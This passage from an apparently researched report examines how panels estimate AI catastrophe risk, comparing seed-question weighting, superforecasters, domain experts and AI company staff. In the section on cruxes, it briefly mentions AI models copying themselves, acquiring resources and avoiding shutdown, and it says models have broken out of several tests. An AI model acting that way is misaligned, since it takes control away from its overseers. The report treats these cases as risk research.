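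All 15 experts who answered every question in that panel had calibration scores below 0.001. The model still gave 98% of the weight to the least badly calibrated of them. After Calleo corrected for the related questions, that expert's score rose to about 0.05 and everyone else's stayed lower. Hanea and Nane think equal weights are a much better choice when the whole panel does badly.

Calleo also simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions and tested the weights on new questions. With the best-scoring cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the forecasts were little or no better than with equal weights. Without a cut-off, the forecasting error was 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights. Real experts may not behave like simulated ones, but an organiser with a small panel has good reason to leave out the cut-off and to publish the equal-weight result beside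 the weighted one.

### Seeds for an event without precedent

Seed questions must have known answers, so none can be about an unprecedented AI catastrophe. The cross-validation studies show that skill on some seed questions carries over to other seed questions from the same panel, but not that it carries over to questions about such a catastrophe.

Panels have used the model on similarly alarming subjects. In one of Colson and Cooke's 33 cases, 12 experts estimated how people would respond to various doses of biological weapons agents. Performance weights scored about twice as well as equal weights on the hidden seed questions. That is encouraging, but it does not show whether the panel was right about how people would respond in an attack.

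Organisers of an AI panel would have to choose seeds from related subjects. Hanea and Nane rank seeds by subject and timing. The best come from the same subject as the questions of interest and ask about the near future, so nobody can already know the answer. Questions about the past in a neighbouring subject are a last resort. The table compares four possible kinds of seed.

| Kind of seed | Example | Skill should carry over to |
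|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks | The highest score any model will reach on a hacking test within three months | How capable models will soon be |
| Incident counts | The number of voice-cloning scams that a public database will add next quarter | How often common kinds of misuse come to light |
| Past security events | The hours a company took to detect a break-in, taken from an unpublished report | How quickly people detect and stop an incident |
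| Other experts' answers | The panel's median estimate for one of the questions of interest | The opinions of the panel |

Benchmark questions take little effort and produce answers quickly. However, a perfect record of predicting puzzle scores would not show which group in the Cybench workshop was right about real attacks. Benchmark seeds are also likely to be strongly correlated, because one unexpectedly capable model could score above everyone's range on every test. In Calleo's analysis, if every pair of seeds has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent seeds. An AI company's employee may also have seen unpublished results, in which case the question tests their access to information rather than their judgement.

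Incident counts concern actual harm, but an expert could predict them well just by knowing what the databases tend to record. Predicting them well is also weak evidence that an expert understands rare, large incidents.

Past security events are the most promising of the four. Many steps in the escaped-model scenario, such as noticing a strange process or persuading a cloud company to suspend an account, resemble steps in ordinary break-ins. Organisers could take the answers from confidential reports, as long as nobody on the panel has read them. A staged escape would also work as a seed if the panel gave its estimates beforehand. But a human intruder may behave differently from an AI model, and these seeds would not show who can judge how much damage a model would do.

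*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) used the fourth kind of question in a survey about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The 67 participants, who included AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters, also predicted how others in their field would answer on two topics. Caviola and Saad checked whether the accuracy of these predictions correlated with about 50 of the participants' other answers. Four correlations were significant at the usual threshold, but chance alone would produce two or three, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

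The clearest pattern was that people who predicted their colleagues' answers well also expected the population of such systems to grow faster once the first existed. This does not show that fast growth is more likely. Caviola and Saad note that a good score may only reflect a good guess about who else was taking the survey. Weighting experts by these scores would favour people who understand the panel's shared views, including any that are wrong.

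### Will the skill carry over?

Skill at one kind of estimate often fails to transfer to another. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs found in 1988 that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict their performance on questions from their own field. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. This is a problem for AI scenarios because the estimated risk can depend heavily on how one step affects the next, and ordinary seed questions would not identify the experts who judge this well.

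The classical model uses questions about quantities, such as hours, dollars or numbers of attacks. A version exists for the probabilities of single events, but it needs many more seed questions and organisers have rarely used it. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing the two types and recommend asking seed questions in exactly the same format as the questions of interest. Weights derived from experts' estimates of detection times are therefore a poor basis for combining their answers to "What is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030?"

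The habit of giving ranges that are too narrow seems the most likely to carry over from seed questions to AI incidents, because it depends less on knowledge of a particular subject. If an expert's ranges miss six answers out of ten on ordinary break-ins, planners have little reason to trust a narrow range from that expert for an escaped model. A good score is weaker evidence, since someone can understand ordinary break-ins well and know nothing about how an AI model would behave. No study has tested this for AI incidents, but the reasoning suggests that planners should use seed questions to question overconfident answers and not to pick a single expert to follow.

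Some parts of a scenario may have no usable seed questions. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that analysts also describe uncertainty in ways that do not require a probability.

### Seed questions in AI risk panels

No AI risk panel appears to have published estimates weighted by its members' answers to seed questions. SaferAI weights its experts equally, and the MIT panellists had no tested record as forecasters. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues described calibration against known answers as a key unresolved problem for AI risk estimates. They suggested adapting ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of people and AI systems but does not yet cover the technical questions most relevant to AI risk.

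The closest use of the method in AI research treats language models as the experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's weights to combine several models' answers to exam questions. Accuracy rose from 85.9% with five seed questions per subject to 87.4% with 50. Exam questions have known answers, and models can answer many of them without fatigue, but few human experts would answer 50 seed questions before starting on the real ones.

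Human panels have not tried this method partly because of the expertise it requires. Cooke and colleagues say that writing good seed questions requires deep knowledge of the subject, and that the hardest part is finding analysts who can run the method and explain it to officials. The specialists who help write the seed questions cannot then serve on the panel, which is a serious loss in a field as small as AI risk.

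An organiser could start with only the parts of a scenario that have suitable seed questions. These could include the quantities on which SaferAI's experts disagreed most, such as the damage per attack. The organiser could draw fifteen questions from unpublished breach reports, covering different industries and years so that one surprise could not affect them all. The experts' answers would show whether those who gave the narrowest ranges were right to be so confident.

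## How domain experts and generalist forecasters differ

Organisers who have no usable seed questions can still recruit superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. They earned that record on questions about the next year or two, such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost, not on questions about AI. Choosing between superforecasters and AI specialists can strongly affect how dangerous AI appears to a planner. When researchers gave both groups the same questions in 2022, the specialists thought an AI catastrophe this century was nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did.

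### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with an economist who helped to run the tournament. Karger said that earlier estimates mostly came from single authors or quick polls, and that their definitions ranged from AI having a bad effect to AI killing everyone. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, and defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The MIT study counted a million deaths as catastrophic, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

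Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. In the final stage, each team read the other teams' forecasts and revised its own once more. Participants also voted on which teammates had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash.

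Good forecasts about the year 2100 are hard to reward. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-term proxies for the outcome are hard to find. The organisers set money aside to pay for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. For later dates, they also asked participants to predict the superforecasters' and experts' answers, and rewarded close guesses. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, this kind of reward improved short-run forecasts about as much as paying for accuracy did, but that does not show that it helps with forecasts for 2100.

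The table shows the final medians. The AI figures come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, which quotes The Economist, and Karger gave the others in the interview.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
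| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| An asteroid or another natural event causes human extinction | about 0.004% | 0.004% |

The last row is useful because scientists have evidence of how often large asteroids have hit the Earth. If the experts were more pessimistic about everything, or worse at handling small probabilities, they should have given a higher figure than the forecasters there too. The two groups differed only on questions without such a record.

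Months of debate did little to bring the experts and superforecasters into agreement. The experts initially put the probability of extinction caused by AI at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' final figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger was reluctant to attribute this change to persuasion because news during those months may have influenced the participants. More experts than superforecasters also dropped out. The quality of the debate varied. In some exchanges, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates, a superforecaster replied that these were one person's opinion, and the discussion ended there.

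### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated progress in AI. The next table shows the average probability each group gave to four AI outcomes that occurred.

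| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, although their figures were also low. The four are not fully independent tests of skill, because they all reflect the same surprise, the rapid progress of language models.

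The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better knowledge of AI could explain the first result, but so could a general tendency among experts to expect progress in their own field.

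Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no incident will be right until one occurs, so its accuracy offers an emergency planner little reassurance.

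The institute also found that all the correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their views of long-run risk were close to zero, so the accuracy scores give a planner no reason to favor either 2.1% or 12%. More questions will resolve in 2030 and may be more informative.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A planner who consults only one expert will therefore miss about half of the uncertainty, even if that expert is honest about being unsure.

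By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected some AI milestones sooner than the experts did. In the 2022 tournament, the experts had expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Both groups gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

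In the same survey, experts and superforecasters compared AI's likely effect on society by 2040 with that of earlier technologies, using a ten-point scale where credit cards are a seven and electricity is an eight. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. Both groups may still have been updating too slowly. They expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had already measured three hours and six minutes in early May.

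The comparison between 2022 and 2026 is loose because both the questions and the panels differ. The question about general intelligence counts as answered when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists, so the result also depends on who is on the panel. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already revised its first report after critics found an error in how it presented another question about panellists' future verdicts.

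Superforecasters and experts can agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about the danger. In the 2026 survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts.

### A search for decisive questions

Critics of the tournament suspected that the two sides would have moved closer if they had focused on AI and debated for longer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by asking 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. It published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

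The institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so they were not typical of experts and superforecasters. Of the eleven sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

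Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

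Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed, mainly because almost nothing they expected to learn by 2030 would settle the matter. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics gave such a finding a chance of about 1%, so they did not expect to change their minds, but they said it would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold, to about 1%. The concerned group would worry less if 2030 came without such a finding.

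That crux is close to the escaped-model scenario, and AI models have since broken out of several tests, so the institute could usefully ask the same 22 people about it again. METR (2025) later worked with the institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, partly because people who accept the same test results still disagree about what those results imply.

The two groups' long-run forecasts were closer than their headline figures. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction or a halving of the population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But they disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future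 by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics distrusted such arguments and wanted real demonstrations of danger. Scenario writers will probably see the same split on their own panels, because a scenario for an event without precedent is an argument with several steps.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the lack of movement in the original tournament arose because people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. They report as evidence that participants most convinced of AI's dangers gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. That pattern alone is weak evidence, since anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only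 once it is much more capable would answer the same way. But these participants also overestimated how worried other people were, which is harder to explain by their beliefs about technology.

### What explains the gap?

The simplest explanation is that AI experts know how AI works and can see mechanisms that generalists miss. Their better forecasts of AI test scores support this. However, the groups disagreed most about the consequences of capable AI. The experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Predicting such growth, or a catastrophe, also requires knowledge of governments, armies and markets, and machine-learning researchers have no special training in these.

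Another possibility is that people who worry about AI are more likely to become experts on its risks and to join a study of them. The same concern applies to the volunteers in the MIT study. The tournament's organisers recruited partly through their own networks, and 42% of their experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample. Their answers were close to those in earlier surveys, but worried people may have been keener to answer those surveys too. Selection may also have made the gap between the two groups smaller. The most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks so small that they would rather do something else. If many others did the same, an unselected group of superforecasters would have given even lower figures.

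Superforecasters usually begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, which can mislead them if AI has no true precedent. The sceptics in the 2023 project started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. Such caution helped superforecasters predict climate technology but hurt their forecasts on AI. The concerned group also drew on a precedent, noting that the arrival of humans drove many large mammals to extinction. The dispute is therefore partly about which past events AI resembles, and neither knowledge of AI nor skill at forecasting settles that.

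The last explanation is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%, between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. It then showed them the probabilities of some rare events, and the median fell to one in 30 million. In a follow-up without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number offered, perhaps meaning only that the risk was very small.

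Reference numbers can also help. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After Karger told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the actual figure of about one in 50,000.

By the time of the 2024 interview, nobody had repeated the public experiment with experts or superforecasters. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four of them were exactly 5%. But both groups could read that list, so it can explain the gap between them only if the experts gave it more weight.

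There is too little research on selection and the choice of precedent to rank them, and the experts' advantage on AI tests is too small to settle the argument about catastrophe. Karger advises testing a decision with each group's figures. If a safeguard is worth buying at both 2.1% and 12%, the planner can buy it without knowing who is right. If it is worth buying only at 12%, the planner should treat the decision as uncertain, because averaging the figures would hide the problem.

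### Does seniority predict accuracy?

Organisers often fill a panel with the most eminent people who will agree to join. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman and colleagues tested whether such people give more accurate answers. They asked specialists to rate themselves and one another, then gave them questions from their own fields with checkable answers. Specialists with more experience, better qualifications and longer publication records received higher ratings but did not reliably answer more accurately.

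The questions did not concern AI or unprecedented disasters. Still, if eminence does not reliably indicate accuracy on questions with checkable answers, an organiser has little reason to rely on it for other questions. Senior people may be valuable for other reasons. For example, a former head of a national emergency centre knows which ministers will need to approve a shutdown, and that knowledge belongs in the scenario even if that person is poor at estimating probabilities.

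### Different people for different tasks

Writing scenarios and estimating their likelihood require different strengths. A list of scenarios improves when one person suggests something nobody else knew about, and a bad suggestion takes only the time needed to reject it. A bad estimate, however, can distort the average, so organisers may prefer the median. If they chose scenarios the same way, keeping only those that most panellists had thought of, they would lose the suggestions that justified recruiting a varied panel.

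It therefore makes sense to recruit scenario writers for specialised and varied knowledge, and estimators for calibration. No study appears to have tested this division of labour on AI incidents. SaferAI's cybercrime study instead had specialists give the estimates and superforecasters lead the discussion.

The two groups still need to talk to each other. Karger, drawing on research into American intelligence agencies, said that officials made little use of accurate crowd forecasts partly because they wanted explanations and not just numbers. The scenario's writers can supply the explanations and answer the estimators' questions. If the writers also give estimates, the organisers should report these separately, because people who have spent weeks on a detailed story may come to overestimate how likely it is.

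Many useful scenario writers are experts on neither AI nor forecasting. A grid engineer knows which substations staff can run by hand if the control software fails, and for how long. An ambulance dispatcher knows what happens when a flood of fake calls arrives during a real emergency. Neither can say how likely an AI model is to escape, and organisers should not press them for a figure. But they can estimate the later steps of a scenario, such as how long a hospital could work without its computer systems, as long as the organisers tell them exactly what has already gone wrong. They may also have incident logs that could provide seed questions.

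Including people from countries that panels usually leave out would change the scenarios in other ways. The MIT study, for example, had few participants from outside Europe and North America. In Kenya, where people use mobile-phone payments every day, an AI-driven fraud that forced a payment service to close for three days could leave people unable to buy food. An official from a country with no major AI developer would ask how the government would learn that a foreign company's model was causing the trouble, and whether anyone at that company would respond to its calls.

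## What AI developers' staff bring to a panel, and how they may bias it

Only an AI company's own employees could say whether anyone would answer if a foreign government phoned at three in the morning about one of its models. They also know how many alarms the security team ignores in a normal week, and which unreleased model would do the most damage if it escaped. A panel that excludes developers' staff loses this knowledge, but if they vote on the probability of an incident, they are judging their own employer's product. The British government included people from AI companies in its scenario work, while the Centre for Future Generations excluded them.

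### What staff can see

Most outsiders can study only the models that companies release. In 2026 METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that unreleased models caused the recent speed-up in the company's research. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October. Since October 2025, its models' benchmark scores had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

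Someone who saw only the released models could have missed that AI progress was accelerating. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. He adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up the work by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, had been saying publicly for some time that progress was accelerating. So staff can be right where well-informed outsiders are wrong, although this is one episode, and Mowshowitz had agreed with the companies beforehand.

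Staff also know how safeguards work day to day. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A scenario in which a person reads each agent's output before anything happens would therefore be wrong, at least at Anthropic. Outsiders know this only because the company chose to publish it. Staff at other companies could say whether the same is true there. They could also describe near misses that never reached a database, or name the person with authority to pause a model, whom Carlucci and colleagues could not identify from public documents.

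### Which way each bias pushes

Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, and a finding that their product is dangerous could bring regulation, lawsuits or embarrassment. This should push their estimates of risk down. The amount of money at stake can be very large. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* noted that when METR published its findings in November 2026, Anthropic was preparing what could be the biggest initial public offering ever.

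Financial interest can also lead staff to state higher risks. Warning that a model is dangerously powerful advertises its power. A company about to sell shares has a legal motive to list every danger, since investors may sue over one it left out. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that Anthropic gave nearly a third of its prospectus to existential risks to humanity. The pressure to understate risk is probably strongest when staff are asked whether their own company's safeguards will fail, because they would get the blame.

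Belief in rapid AI progress pushes estimates up. People who expect AI to become extremely capable within a few years are more likely to want to build it, and they also tend to expect worse accidents. Some companies also attract people who are already worried. A survey of a quite different group shows how strongly self-selection may affect an average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% for a similar question. The wording differed slightly and AI advanced a good deal between the surveys, so self-selection may account for only part of the gap.

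Shared information can push estimates either way, and it makes a group of colleagues look like better evidence than it is. They read the same internal test results and hear one another's opinions at lunch, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two colleagues' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The average of n colleagues' estimates is then about as reliable as the average of

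n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. If ρ is 0.5, ten colleagues count as 1.8 judges, and even a thousand would count as fewer than two. If ρ is 0.1, ten colleagues count as about five.

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for an AI company, and colleagues sometimes disagree in public. IBTimes UK's *'Sugarcoating the Risk'* contrasts two forecasts from Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, warned in May 2025 that AI could push American unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In July 2026 the chief economist, Peter McCrory, did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. Both could be right, because the forecasts cover different periods, but an organiser who heard from only one of them would get a very different impression of the company's view depending on which one it was.

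Confidentiality can also bias a panel in either direction. An employee may have an excellent reason for an estimate but be unable to share it. Rowe and Wright's experiment suggested that panellists improve their forecasts when they see one another's reasons, so an unexplained estimate is much less useful to the rest of the panel. They can ignore it or defer to the employee's presumed knowledge, which they can't check.

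Confidentiality can limit outside scrutiny even when a company wants it. Anthropic invited METR in but removed parts of its report before publication. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, and an employee on a panel could honestly give it for withholding the most important evidence anyone on the panel has.

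### How Anthropic's staff differ from the public

The largest published comparison of a developer's staff with other people is Anthropic's own. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and the company's employees mostly the same questions. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff took part, both groups in August 2026.

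| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI already run and publish a scientific study as a professional would? | about 25% yes | about 25% yes |
| Will it be able to by 2027? | 38% yes | about 90% yes |
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% yes | 91% yes |
| How much of your own work will AI be able to do by 2030? | 28% on average (workers only) | 75% on average |

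The two groups agree about what AI can do now but disagree about the speed of change. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian news report, argues that privileged access cannot explain the whole gap, because it should also have raised the staff's opinion of current AI. That is a fair point, but staff may have been thinking of released models when they answered about the present, while their experience with several unreleased ones shaped their view of the pace.

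Familiarity with AI may explain some of the gap. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. But people may use AI more because they are already enthusiastic about it. *Anthropic 内部调查*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, adds that staff have larger budgets for AI tools, while American workers more often have physical or service jobs. The difference in jobs helps to explain the last row of the table but not the row about Nobel prizes.

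The two surveys also offered different answer options. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, notes that the public could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". This difference is unlikely to account for a gap of 52 percentage points. When the public survey was repeated in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery, so the public had moved a little towards the staff.

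For an organiser, the survey's main weakness is that it compares staff with the general public, who would not be on the panel, rather than with university researchers or security specialists. Another weakness is that its questions covered AI's abilities and the economy, not incidents.

Most of the staff expected American unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most workers expected about 8% or less. However, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that AI practitioners were more positive than the public about AI's long-term impact, although only 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public held favourable views. People who work on AI may expect it to be more capable, more beneficial and more disruptive than other people do, so an organiser cannot correct staff estimates by moving them all in the same direction.

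### Staff surveys as safety evidence

Anthropic also uses its employees' judgement to decide how dangerous a model is. Its system cards, which report a new model's test results, have included staff surveys since at least the Claude 4 card in May 2025. The cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 later that year also included them.

The surveys became more important as models began to pass the automated tests of whether they could do research on their own. By February 2026, most of these tests were too easy to be informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic inferred from this conclusion that the risk of the model automating research was very low. None of the 16 thought the model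 could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

These employees were well placed to judge, since they used the model for the work in question and knew what a junior researcher does. But they were few, they worked together, and their employer wanted to release the model. Even if all 16 had been drawn at random and had answered independently, a unanimous answer would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. If the correlation between their errors was 0.5, the 16 together gave less information than two independent judges would.

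A majority verdict would be a poor basis for such a decision. If four of the 16 had said that the model could do the job, they would have been outvoted, even though they might have been the ones who had worked out how to use it. A company that relies on staff surveys should publish the minority's reasons and also survey some people it does not employ.

### Opinion and measured error

The gap between 39% and 91% is a difference of opinion, and nobody can say which group is miscalibrated until 2030. Researchers can measure error only by comparing judgements with outcomes, as METR did in 2025 with programmers who used AI tools.

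In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

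These programmers did not work for AI developers, so the result does not measure the judgment of developers' staff. It shows that people can use a tool every day and still misjudge its effect on their own work. Outsiders did even worse, with machine-learning specialists predicting a 38% cut in time and economists a 39% cut. The study therefore supports measuring such effects but offers little support for replacing insiders with outsiders.

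METR published a follow-up in February 2026, using newer tools. Programmers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result ruled out no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had become so reluctant to work without AI that they held back tasks that might have been randomly assigned to be done without it. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools. It is much harder to say whether programmers still overestimate how much AI helps them.

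By late 2026, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model were telling METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That figure measures how much faster people think they do their own jobs, whereas the 1.9-fold rise in the pace of benchmark progress reflects how fast the company's models improve, which also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take to run. The gap between the two figures therefore does not show that the employees exaggerated sixfold. The figure of 12 came from informal polls and interviews, and nobody has tested it as METR tested the programmers' estimates.

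No published study seems to have scored developers' staff on forecasts of AI incidents, so claims that they underestimate such incidents out of self-interest, or overestimate them out of anxiety, are conjectures. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes people from AI companies and asks questions with checkable answers, so its organisers could publish a comparison of company staff and other panellists as the answers come in.

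### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have compared company employees with other experts in several older industries, and the results do not all point the same way.

Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed toxicologists about the dangers of chemicals (*Intuitive Toxicology*, 1992). Those in industry considered chemicals less dangerous than those in universities and government did. This may be because people underrate the risks of what their employer sells, or because toxicologists who trust chemicals are more willing to work for chemical companies. The study did not establish which group was right.

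*The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three surveys of experts in the United States and Europe. Compared with academics, industry experts expected nuclear power in 2030 to cost 32% more, and public-sector experts expected it to cost 14% more. The nuclear industry has little to gain from forecasting high costs, since it wants to sell reactors. Its experts may have known more about how construction goes wrong, in which case their pessimism would be a reason to include them.

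Verdolini and colleagues (2015) did the same for solar panels, with 65 experts from five surveys, and found that the type of employer made no difference to the central estimates. Nemet, Anadón and Verdolini (2017) later analysed forecasts from 169 experts across five energy technologies and found that company experts generally gave narrower ranges than academics and public-sector experts did. The forecasts are for 2030, so nobody can yet say whether the company experts were overconfident. Seed questions could help an organiser find out whether AI companies' staff also give narrower ranges.

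While serving on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, and managers said about 1 in 100,000. The Shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, or one in 68. Both groups worked on the same programme and had reasons to want it to succeed, yet the engineers' estimate was roughly right and the managers' was too low by a factor of more than a thousand. An organiser who invites "someone from the company" should therefore care a lot about which person it sends.

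### The companies' own crisis exercises

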